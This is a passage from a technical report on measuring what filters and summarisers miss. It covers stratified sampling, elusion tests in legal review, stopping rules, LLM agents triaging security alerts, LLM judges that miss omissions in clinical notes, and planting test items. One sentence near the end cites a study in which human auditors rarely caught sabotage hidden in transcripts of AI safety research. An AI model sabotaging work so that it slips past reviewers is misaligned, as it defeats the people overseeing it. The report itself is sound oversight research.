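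Because the auditor has sampled some items more heavily than others, a plain average would be wrong. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator corrects for this by dividing each important item by its chance of selection and adding up the results:

estimated number missed = sum of 1 / (chance of selection), over all important items in the sample

An alert that had a one in thirty chance of selection counts as thirty alerts in the estimate. The estimator is unbiased if every item has some chance of selection and the auditor knows that chance. An auditor who never samples the lowest-scoring items learns nothing about them.

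Suppose the security company can label 700 of its 9,800 closed alerts and puts most of the effort into the near misses:

| | Near misses | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Closed alerts | 800 | 9,000 |
| Sampled | 400 | 300 |
| Each sampled alert stands for | 2 | 30 |
| Real alerts in the sample | 20 | 1 |
| Estimated real alerts in the group | 40 | 30 |
| Standard error | 6 | 29 |

The software missed an estimated 70 real alerts and forwarded 150, so its estimated recall is 68%. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance. The low-score group accounts for about 96% of the variance, which is the square of the standard error, although it supplied only one of the 21 real alerts in the sample. Without that alert, the analysts would have estimated recall at 79%, and with one more like it, they would have estimated 60%.

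This plan also used labels inefficiently. Its standard error was about 30, and a simple random sample of 700 from the whole discard set would have matched it. If the analysts had taken 175 near misses and 525 low-score alerts, the standard error would have fallen to about 25. A large group with a low error rate may need most of the sample, even though auditors naturally want to look where they expect to find mistakes. Stratification helps more when the scores are good enough that hardly any real alerts end up at the bottom, but the operator can't be sure of that before the audit.

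The usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors is unreliable with so few finds. For the low-score group, it would run from about −28 to 88 real alerts, while the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from roughly 1 to 166. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that Webber found that the normal approximation, which the usual interval relies on, performs poorly for recall.

### When the discard set is not the only place to look

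In many legal reviews, both software and human reviewers reject documents. The software queues documents that are likely to be relevant, reviewers mark each one relevant or not, and the software learns from their decisions. If a reviewer rejects a relevant document, it is left out of the output but is not among the unread documents, so an elusion sample drawn from the unread documents can't catch the mistake.

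ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by Douglas Forrest, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical review of five million documents:

| | Marked relevant | Marked not relevant | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant on second review | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

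With an elusion sample alone, the 250,000 goes unchecked and estimated recall is 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Horvitz-Thompson estimation, with the reviewers' decisions defining two of the strata, corrects this overestimate.

The example is extreme, since its reviewers wrongly reject 40% of the documents in the middle group, but real cases show large gaps too. Forrest cites a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran, Grossman, Cormack and colleagues on 169,000 documents from a real review. In some tests the elusion method gave a recall of 94% where the fuller sample gave 65%, and in another it gave 91% where the fuller sample gave 55%. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave found a similar gap. One review tool reported 100% recall because an elusion sample contained no relevant documents, but an expert who labelled a random sample of the whole collection,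 without knowing how the review had treated each document, put recall at 64%.

Forrest works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs, who usually want the other side to search harder, but courts have accepted the argument. In the Uber sexual assault litigation and in the Insulin Pricing litigation, judges rejected proposals to rely on an elusion sample alone and required samples from all three groups. The makers of review software also acknowledge the limitation. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the help page for a widely used tool, explains that validation assumes earlier human decisions were correct and tells users to run their own quality checks.

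The fuller sample also has a weakness, because half of the relevant documents in Forrest's example come from second reviewers overruling first reviewers, and competent reviewers often disagree. If some of those 200 documents were arguable, the true recall would be higher than 37%. A third opinion on the overruled documents would help separate mistakes from differences of judgement.

At the security company, analysts dismissed 50 of the 200 forwarded alerts as false alarms. Suppose 10 of those were real and the software had closed another 50 real alerts. The software forwarded 160 of the 210 real alerts, so its recall is 76%. The analysts dismissed 10 of those 160, so the recall of the software and analysts together is 150 / 210, or 71%. A company can use the first figure to choose between products and the second to judge how well it is protected.

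### Certifying that a review has found enough

An elusion test measures a review that has already stopped, but reviewers also need to know when they can stop. Their own impressions of how much they have found are a poor guide. *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2016) cites a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which legal teams believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents but had found 20%.

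Teams commonly repeat the elusion test. They review until few relevant documents turn up, then sample the rest. If the sample is clean, they stop. Otherwise they use it as training material and continue reviewing. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain that this is biased because the team stops at the first sample that happens to be clean. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing an inadequate review. If the review doesn't improve between tests, a team that runs five tests has a 23% chance of passing at least one.

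Cormack and Grossman proposed a safer rule. Before the review begins, someone labels random documents until ten relevant ones turn up. The reviewers then search without knowing which ten these are, and they stop when they have found all ten. This guarantees at least 70% recall with 95% confidence. The rule fails only if all ten are among the first 70% of relevant documents that the reviewers find, and the chance of that is 0.7^10, or about 3%. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) extends the proof to any recall target. For 90% recall with the same confidence, the initial random sample must contain about 30 relevant documents instead of 10.

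Lewis and colleagues generalised the rule so that reviewers need not find the whole sample. Someone first collects a random sample of r relevant documents, and the review stops when it has reached j of them. The team sets j in advance as the smallest number that a review would have at most a 5% chance of reaching if it had found only the target share of all relevant documents. For a target of 80% and r = 30, j is 28, because a review that had found exactly 80% would reach 28 or more only 4.4% of the time.

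| Relevant documents in the sample (r) | Stop after reaching (j) | Share of the sample reached |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

Every row has the same guarantee of at least 80% recall with 95% confidence. A larger sample lets the team stop sooner because it doesn't have to find the last few documents. In a simulation on news articles, Lewis and colleagues found one category in which the worst-case review effort was 14 times higher with 14 sample documents than with 30. In another, the worst run with 14 went through almost the entire collection before stopping. With a small sample, one irrelevant document mislabelled as relevant could also keep the reviewers searching for a long time.

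The guarantee holds for any order of review and any software, provided that the sample is random, its labels are correct, and the review cannot favour the sampled documents. The problems Lewis and colleagues leave for later work include collections that are still growing and reviewers who disagree.

An operator can also use the method on a ranked list to set a filter's cutoff. The security company could label random alerts until it had 30 real ones, sort those by the software's score, and place the cutoff at the 28th from the top. If 3% of all alerts are real, this would take about 1,000 labels. The result would apply to the alerts the sample came from, and to next month's alerts only if they resembled this month's.

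Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari have since worked out guarantees for filters that are already in place. When the operator can't label everything that the filter passed on, it can sample both sides. Suppose a filter passes on 10,000 documents and drops 90,000. Reviewers find 200 relevant documents in a sample of 400 from the first group, and 2 in a sample of 1,000 from the second. The best estimate of recall is 97%. For a guarantee, the auditor combines the lowest plausible rate among the passed documents (45%, or 4,500 documents) with the highest plausible rate among the dropped ones (0.72%, or about 650):

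recall ≥ 4,500 / (4,500 + 650) ≈ 87%

Each of the two limits has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the combined statement holds with at least 95% confidence.

Their main results, like those of Lewis and colleagues, assume correct labels. They also require the operator to settle on the filter before anyone looks at the audit labels. A team that studies the missed items and adjusts the filter needs a fresh sample to certify the new version, because it has fitted the filter to the mistakes that the old sample happened to contain.

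### Missed attacks in security operations centres

Language models now close some of the alerts in security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' systems for attacks. Real attacks can be extremely rare among these teams' alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. Only 9 of the survey's 87 core studies used real operational data or a working deployment. Researchers mostly test on data in which they already know where the attacks are, which avoids the sampling problem.

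Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack. They labelled the resulting alerts by matching them to the attack records, and hid the labels from the AI agents under test. The agents received 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack, and could search the surrounding logs before closing or escalating each one. Five common agent designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. A new design, in which one agent challenges another's conclusion and a third judges between them, missed 3.1%. It also sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts, compared with at most 14% for the other designs.

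These percentages may not carry over to a live centre. Attack alerts made up 18% of the test, far above the rate in real traffic, and 220 of the 225 came from two kinds of website scanning. The main tests also used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The pattern of mistakes may be more useful to auditors than the rates. Agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when they returned something. Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 investigations that had produced no search results, and 211 of those closures (18%) were wrong. An operator could treat alerts closed after an empty search as a separate stratum and sample it heavily.

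*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company's systems and recorded which events belonged to each attack, so that lost attacks could be counted separately from closed alerts. If an attack sets off four alerts and the model closes three, analysts can still find it through the fourth. Even by this more lenient measure, language models that removed 90% of the false alarms also lost 31% to 44% of the attacks they were shown.

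Canale then used fixed rules to send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, so the model handled only the rest. In three simulated worlds, the model lost none of the 25 attacks it handled. By the exact form of the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 11%. In three new worlds, the model lost four attacks. The complete system found only 61% of all attacks in the first set of worlds and 57% in the second, because earlier stages also missed some.

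Some studies leave missed attacks out of their results. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested a team of cooperating agents on investigations from real security centres. False positives fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, and a combined score for precision and recall rose from 0.66 to 0.78. The paper lists recall as a measure but gives no separate figure for it, so a buyer can't tell what share of real threats the system closed.

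### Filters that learn to hide more

Many alert filters learn from analysts' decisions. If analysts keep dismissing a certain kind of alert, the filter starts to close those alerts itself. Ndichu and colleagues warn that this feedback could cause "suppression drift" and call for safeguards. They don't define the term or measure the effect, but they presumably mean that the filter hides more and more over time. Once a filter closes every alert of one kind, analysts stop seeing them, so their decisions can no longer correct the filter if attacks begin to trigger those alerts.

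Canale's experiments with a small language model offer the nearest evidence. After supervised training on labelled alerts, the model closed 36% of attack alerts of types it had not seen before. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, raised that figure in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%. A second round of supervised training instead lowered it to 13%. Retraining can therefore make a filter hide more attacks or fewer, so a company that retrains its filter can't assume that the previous audit still applies. The experiments compared training methods in a simulation and did not follow a live filter over time.

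Random samples can reveal drift, but only slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in elusion from 0.5% to 1%, analysts would need to label about 4,700 closed alerts before the change and as many after it. Operators can monitor the share of alerts that the filter closes without labeling any alerts, and a sudden rise is a good reason to take a larger sample. They should also send a small random share of alerts to analysts whatever the filter decides, so that analysts keep labeling the types of alerts it closes.

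### How large a sample to take

The right sample size depends mainly on prevalence, the share of all incoming items that are important. When a filter drops nearly everything, the highest elusion rate compatible with a target recall is roughly:

prevalence × (1 − target recall)

Dividing 3 by that rate gives the smallest sample that could demonstrate the target with 95% confidence:

| Prevalence | Sample for 75% recall | Sample for 90% recall | Labelling time for 90% recall, at five minutes an item |
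|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1% | 1,200 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 0.1% | 12,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 0.01% | 120,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |

An operator who doesn't know the prevalence of important items can estimate it from the share of items already confirmed as important. That share understates the prevalence, so the resulting sample will be larger than necessary.

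These sizes work only if the sample contains no important items. If it contains one, the operator needs about 1.6 times as many labels to support the same claim, and if it contains three, about 2.6 times as many. Even a filter with a true recall of 95% has only about a 22% chance of producing a sample with no important items at the sizes given for 90%. Before labelling starts, the operator should choose both the sample size and how many important items it may contain, as Bat-Leah did with a sample of 1,078 and a limit of seven. Adding labels until the result looks acceptable would bring back the bias of repeated testing.

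Smaller discard sets need somewhat fewer labels because the sample covers a noticeable part of the whole. A sample of N × (1 − 0.05^(1/m)) items with no misses is enough to rule out m or more misses among N discarded items. The security company, with 150 real alerts forwarded and 9,800 alerts closed, would need about 560 labels to show 75% recall for one month and about 1,580 to show 90%.

Spreading the audit over a longer period saves far more work. Over a year of similar months, the company would forward 1,800 real alerts and close 117,600. A clean sample of about 1,740 closed alerts would then show 90% recall for the year. That means reviewing 145 alerts a month, which takes about 12 hours. Because the result would describe the whole year, it could hide one bad month. If the company changes the filter because of what it finds in the sample, it should start a new count.

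Ndichu and colleagues cite a large centre where the prevalence is 0.01%. At that rate, no realistic amount of random sampling will show that recall is high. Operators in that position can still sample to rule out very large failures, but to measure recall they will need to plant items of known importance in the filter's input.

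## Checking summaries for missing information with people and models

The security company can sample its closed alerts because each one is a separate item. Omissions from a summary aren't recorded separately, so an auditor has to find them by comparing the summary with its source. Because this is slow, many operators use a model judge, a language model that assesses another model's output. In tests, model judges have been fairly good at spotting false statements in a summary but much worse at spotting missing information.

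### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a very simple form of the task by giving language models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, then asking which lines were missing. The 4,302 test cases used poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). An ordinary program that compares files line by line could solve all of them.

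The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall, because a model could get perfect recall by copying out the whole document. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71%. It scored 95% on numbers and 87% on poems but only 31% on code, where no model scored above 40%. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that omissions are harder to catch in a nearly complete summary.

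Three of the models also had to find Harry Potter lines that the researchers had inserted into poems and code. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. The same three scored between 30% and 74% on finding deletions in poems and between 29% and 36% on finding them in code. Part of this gap may come from the choice of insertions, since a line from Harry Potter stands out in a poem.

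Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which most current language models draw on earlier text. For each new word, the model compares a query with a key for every earlier word and takes information from the words whose keys match best. A deleted line has no key in the edited copy, so the model has nothing there to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something:

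| Model | Average F1, gaps unmarked | Average F1, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

The average relative gain was 42%, and a row of underscores in place of the words gave a smaller gain. The result fits the attention hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because markers also show the model where the gaps are and how many there are. An auditor can't use this fix, because marking the gaps in a summary requires knowing where they are.

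Attention does not always prevent models from noticing omissions, however, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95% at finding missing numbers when the gaps weren't marked. The leaderboard on the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, covers 14 models, none newer than 2025, so it doesn't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 perform.

In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, a similar task using text with stray spaces inside words, which scanning software often leaves. Scores for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku fell as the damage increased, then partly recovered once nearly every letter stood alone. Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 at every level of damage but mostly failed to help Gemini. An operator who audits summaries of scanned documents should therefore clean up the text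 first, or at least test the judge on text with the same faults.

AbsenceBench deletes whole lines and leaves the rest unchanged. A real summary rewords what it keeps and leaves out most of the source on purpose, so a list of everything missing would be long and mostly useless. The auditor needs an answer key, a list of what the summary should contain, made independently of the summary.

### An answer key for clinical notes

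AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in such notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges can find such omissions. The study comes from Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and recommends two methods, one of which the authors designed. They have released the test notes, the prompts and the judgements on those notes, so others can check most of the work.

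To test a judge, Fox and colleagues needed notes that certainly lacked a particular fact. The clinicians' notes in two public collections of simulated consultations were too unreliable to serve as an answer key. The team checked 98 of them against the transcripts, and every one had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind in the first collection, at 56% of discrepancies of all grades. Other notes recorded a guess as a fact, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. An AI scribe graded against these notes could lose marks for recording something correctly.

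Clinicians also leave things out deliberately, and Fox and colleagues accept that a concise note can be a good one. Their standard is stricter and easier to measure. It asks whether facts established in the transcript survive into the note. They built the key and the test notes in four steps:

1. A language model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing any note. Each fact had to come with a supporting quotation.
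2. Three model critics looked for unsupported facts, for trivia and important gaps, and for information that could not have come from the transcript. The model had one chance to fix serious problems. If any remained, the researchers dropped the list.
3. The researchers used the list to repair the clinician's note, which gave them a complete version.
4. They removed one fact from the complete note, and a panel of models checked that it was gone and that the note still read naturally.

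To check the first step, the researchers ran it on consultations they had scripted, whose facts they knew. In the 27 of 30 lists that the critics accepted, it recovered 646 of 650 facts. Recordings of spoken consultations were harder. An early version of the prompt left serious problems in a third of the lists from one collection, partly because it turned garbled speech into confident statements. Later versions cut this to 7%. An operator who copies the method should expect to revise the prompt for its own recordings.

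The fourth step was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the panel's check. The researchers therefore also made notes in which a fragment or a full restatement of the removed fact remained elsewhere. The main test used 293 notes with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered, each paired with its complete version.

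### Grading how much an omission matters

A missing drug allergy is more serious than a missing remark about the weather, so the researchers also graded each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. Two models that graded the same details without written guidance agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa = 0.177). Kappa was 0.662 with a written rubric.

The rubric probably explains much of the improvement, but other conditions also differed. The first figure comes from two models of the same family grading 171 details, and the second from two models of different families grading 683. When the second pair disagreed, the benchmark used the lower grade.

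A clinician with no other role in the study later applied the rubric to 12 findings without seeing the existing grades. Nine grades matched and the other three were one grade apart. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people can use the rubric too. An operator whose written standard has several severity grades should run the same check before reporting how many omissions were serious.

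### What the judges could and could not see

Fox and colleagues tested eight simple judge designs. Some judges checked only whether the note was accurate, and others also checked whether it was complete. Some gave a yes or no answer, and others gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked each question once or asked it eight times and combined the answers.

The first measure was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below its complete version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Across the eight designs, the results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Four of the designs show the pattern:

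| What the judge checked | Answer | Times asked | Paired: added or altered | Paired: omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes or no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes or no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

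The last two columns matter more to an operator, who has only one version of each note. Asking a yes-or-no judge about completeness raised the share of notes with omissions that it flagged from about 10% to 42%, but it also flagged about a third of the complete notes. The judge flagged more notes overall without becoming much better at telling the two kinds apart. An operator who tested it only on notes with omissions would have seen the higher detection rate and thought the new prompt was a success.

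Rewording the prompt helped a little in one case. When the researchers told Composo's own judge to report omissions, it flagged 26% of the notes with omissions, compared with 13% when the prompt didn't mention them. It flagged 12% of complete notes with either prompt. The researchers also tried software that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that score best. Some of the new prompts scored better on the notes used to select them, but not on other notes.

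These results describe one GPT-family model that had to answer without reasoning first. With reasoning allowed, one of the simple judges improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on omissions in a smaller set of pairs. A Gemini-family judge with the same prompts also did better on single notes. One design detected about 20% of notes with omissions while flagging between 1% and 4% of complete ones. Both families still found added or altered content much more easily than omissions, but an operator should test its own judge before assuming it is as weak on omissions as the GPT-family one.

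### Listing the facts before checking the summary

A judge asked "Is anything missing?" has nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues found two ways to turn that question into many specific ones with definite answers, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?"

The pipeline uses several model calls. One model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second stage removes weak items and grades the rest for severity. A judge then decides for each fact whether the note contains it. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

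The other method is a single prompt, produced by the prompt-rewriting software, that tells the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The prompt did poorly at first because the judge had no room to carry out the instructions. Once the researchers let the judge reason at length, it gave nearly all complete notes 10 out of 10, so they could flag any note that scored less. The results below use the majority verdict of three runs.

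The list alone accounts for only part of the benefit. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A pipeline that required a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.79.

How the verdicts are combined also affects how many omissions are caught. A typical list has about 38 facts, so a note can lack a critical one, such as an allergy, and still cover 97% of the list. Average coverage was 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. In a held-out test, flagging notes with low coverage caught 7.6% of those with omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

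On the full test set, the pipeline detected 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. The single prompt detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Suppose an operator has 1,000 notes, of which 300 have an omission:

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 300 × 24.6% ≈ 74 | 300 × 36.9% ≈ 111 |
| False flags | 700 × 2.7% ≈ 19 | 700 × 6.2% ≈ 43 |
| Notes with omissions missed | 226 | 189 |
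| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 72% |
| Share of unflagged notes with an omission | 25% | 22% |

The flags are useful, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a note is complete. Before any check, a note has a 30% chance of containing an omission. That chance falls only to 25% if the pipeline doesn't flag the note, and to 22% if the single prompt doesn't. An operator who uses either method to certify unflagged notes as complete will be wrong about more than one in five of them.

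The share of correct flags also depends on how common omissions are. If only 150 of the 1,000 notes had omissions, the single prompt would produce about 55 true flags and 53 false ones.

Both methods do better on critical omissions, of which the pipeline caught 40% and the single prompt 59%. The pipeline costs about ten times as much ($0.45 a note, compared with $0.046), but each of its flags includes the missing fact and its severity. The single prompt returns only a score below 10, so a reviewer has to reread the note against the transcript. A hospital with few reviewers might therefore prefer the pipeline, even though it finds fewer omissions.

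The pipeline and the researchers' method of building the test both start by listing facts from a transcript, so the pipeline might do well because it shares the test's assumptions. Fox and colleagues respond that a different fact-listing method, with its own prompts, separated the pairs about as well. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which had given which verdict. The physician sided with the pipeline every time. But the physician was one of the authors, and nobody outside the team has labelled the omissions in the test notes.

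Fact lists can also miss errors, because a note that contains every listed fact plus an invented one has full coverage. The pipeline's coverage score was much worse than an ordinary judge at distinguishing notes with added or altered content from complete notes. An operator who relies on a list needs a separate accuracy check.

The judge must also see the whole summary before it calls a fact absent. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether something was absent from a record, and varied whether the text they were given covered the whole record. For instance, a conference's complete index can show that it had no paper on a topic, but the titles from a keyword search cannot. Models often treated partial evidence as complete, especially when the text only hinted that it was partial. An operator who splits a long summary into sections and checks each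 one separately could therefore get false reports of omissions. The AI agents that closed alerts after an empty search made a similar mistake.

### Why the thresholds failed on real notes

Fox and colleagues then ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. In a companion study, a panel had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and found nothing wrong with the other 174. The researchers kept the thresholds from the test set:

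| | Notes with omissions flagged | Cleared notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, test notes | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Pipeline, real notes | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, test notes | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Single prompt, real notes | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The single prompt detects 85% of omissions but also raises many false flags. Among 1,000 real notes of which 300 had an omission, it would raise about 255 true flags and 309 false ones. The pipeline would raise about 155 true flags and 157 false ones.

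The methods raised more flags on real notes because those notes omit more facts. The pipeline judged an average of 2.0 facts missing per real note, compared with 1.1 per test note. Each flawed test note lacked one planted fact, and the complete versions had been repaired until they matched the fact list, whereas scribes' notes are not repaired this way.

Some of the flags counted as false may also be correct, since the panel cleared those notes by its own standard. In the companion study, the share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5% depending on the standard. The false-alarm rates for real notes are therefore upper limits.

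After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold on the real notes, it detected 32.2% of those with omissions and flagged 5.2% of the cleared ones. They did not reset the pipeline's rule, so its best performance on real notes is unknown. An operator who buys a judge with a published detection rate should expect to recalibrate it. This requires a set of the operator's own summaries that people have checked carefully, including enough good ones to measure false alarms.

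### When the fact survives somewhere else

Neither method could detect a fact missing from its proper section if the note restated it elsewhere. For example, a note might omit a doctor's finding of a tender abdomen from "Examination" but mention it in the reasoning behind the diagnosis. A reader who checks "Examination" would miss the finding, but a judge that searches the whole note would find it. Of 57 test notes like this, the pipeline flagged none. The single prompt flagged four, or 7%, about the same as its rate for complete notes.

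The judges were arguably right, since the information is still in the note, but Fox and colleagues point out that in 90% of such cases the surviving mention was under a different heading. Whether this matters depends on how people use the note. A doctor who reads all of it will probably notice the finding, but a pharmacist who checks only the allergy section could miss an allergy mentioned under "Plan". The written standard should specify whether a fact has to appear in a particular place. If so, the judge could check each section separately, which Fox and colleagues suggest but did not test.

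### Reviewing an answer key for gaps

If a model writes the answer key, the key can have omissions too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, studied answer sets, which list every acceptable answer to a question. In one test, GPT-5.1 reviewed proposed sets. It saw 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a list of the words that supposedly met the rule. Some lists were correct, and in others the researchers had added wrong words or removed right ones. A second test used synonym sets from WordNet, a dictionary database.

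| Test | Planted error | Reviewer caught it | Reviewer made the same kind of change to a correct list | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Wrong word added | 94% | 64% | 30 points (22 to 40) |
| Rule | Right word removed | 64% | 54% | 9 points (−1 to 20) |
| Synonyms | Wrong word added | 86% | 65% | 20 points (13 to 27) |
| Synonyms | Right word removed | 57% | 84% | −27 points (−34 to −21) |

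The reviewer caught 64% of missing words, but it also added words to 54% of lists that lacked nothing. The interval for the difference includes zero, so the test doesn't show that the reviewer could tell an incomplete list from a complete one. With synonyms, it added words to complete lists more often than it found missing words.

The comparison is somewhat harsh on the reviewer, because any addition to a correct list counts as a false alarm but only the right word counts as a find. WordNet also lacks some real synonyms, so a few of the false alarms may have been good suggestions. The rule test doesn't have this second problem, because a simple program can decide whether each word belongs.

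Chen and colleagues also give a logical reason why omissions are hard to review. A reviewer who can always tell whether a given item belongs on a list can identify a wrong entry by checking it once, but has to think of a missing entry before checking it. The reviewer can't rule out omissions without checking every possible item or knowing how many there should be. If each round of review only deletes wrong entries, precision rises and recall doesn't change. After several rounds of criticism, an operator's answer key may be a short list that everyone agrees on but that still lacks the facts it was missing at the start.

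Operators can avoid this problem when the contents of the key follow a simple rule. Three open models that scored between 26% and 48% when they listed the matching words themselves scored at least 98% when they wrote the rule as a short program, which the researchers then ran. If the standard requires a meeting summary to include every amount of money mentioned, for example, the operator can have a program search the transcript for amounts. No such program can list everything clinically important in a consultation, so the operator can instead have a second person or model list the facts independently and compare the two lists. When GPT-5.1 listed the matching words itself, its score rose from 67% to 98% if it could reason before answering, so a reviewer that reasons might also do better than the one in the table.

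### What human reviewers catch

People don't seem to have the same difficulty catching omissions in particular, although they miss many errors of every kind. In a 2025 study cited by Fox and colleagues, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. The physicians caught between about a quarter and a third of the omissions, and roughly the same share of the objective errors.

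They did this without the source document, so they presumably relied on knowing what a good reply should contain. Such knowledge can help reviewers notice that a message lacks a standard warning, but it helps less with a fact specific to one patient, such as an unusual allergy mentioned once in the consultation. Other published figures for human detection range from about 25% to 92%, depending on the task and on whether reviewers had the source.

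The detection rates for Fox and colleagues' two methods, 25% and 37%, are close to those of Biro's physicians, but the tasks and texts were different, so we can't tell from these figures whether people or models are better. The figures do suggest that a person's signature on a summary is weak evidence that nothing is missing, particularly if that person saw only the summary.

Reviewers can miss problems in longer material even when they have all of it. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) reported in November that people given long research transcripts did little better than chance at spotting sabotage (*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*).

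Reviewers could use the fact-listing method too. They would read the transcript and write down what the summary should contain before they open the summary, so that they have specific facts to look for. If they read a fluent summary first, it may shape their idea of what was important. Fox and colleagues tested this order on models rather than people, but an operator could have reviewers try both orders on a few dozen summaries and compare what they find.

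Operators can also combine human reviewers and model judges through stratified sampling. Suppose the pipeline has flagged 93 of the 1,000 notes, as in the earlier example. Reviewers check all 93 against their transcripts, along with a random 200 of the 907 unflagged notes. If they find omissions in 50 of the 200, then an estimated 227 of the unflagged notes have omissions, with a 95% interval of roughly 170 to 290. Most of the specific omissions to fix come from the notes the judge flagged, and the random sample is used to estimate how many notes with omissions it missed.

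A sample this small works here because omissions are common, but it would be almost useless for rare security alerts. Critical omissions are rarer, so an operator who wants a separate figure for them will need a larger sample.

As with the alerts, the reviewers' misses distort the estimate. If they catch only 70% of omissions, the figure for the unflagged notes rises from 227 to about 324. Before relying on the estimate, the operator should measure the reviewers' catch rate, for instance by including some summaries from which a colleague has deleted known facts.

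## Testing a filter by planting, altering and restoring information

An operator can test a filter by controlling some of the information that goes into it, much as deleting known facts from a summary tests the people who review it. Planting means adding items of known importance to the input and counting how many get through. Altering means submitting pairs of inputs that differ in one respect and comparing the outputs. Both work even if the operator can't see how the filter works inside. Restoring means putting a dropped item back into the filter's output and rerunning the next step, so the operator needs the dropped item and control over that step.

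### Planting items of known importance

At a centre where one alert in 10,000 belongs to a real attack, analysts would have to label about 300,000 randomly chosen closed alerts to show 90% recall. If they instead plant 29 attack alerts and the software passes on all of them, they can be 95% confident that it passes on at least 90% of alerts of that kind, because a filter with a lower pass rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing on all 29 (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). To allow for one miss, they would need to plant 46.

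A planting test has six steps:

1. List the kinds of item that the written standard requires the filter to pass on.
2. Collect or make examples of each kind, for instance from past incidents or from exercises by the company's own test team.
3. Choose the number of examples and the pass mark in advance.
4. Insert the examples at random times through the normal intake, and keep the list of them where neither the filter nor the analysts can read it.
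5. Count how many of each kind got through, and find the step at which each missing one disappeared.
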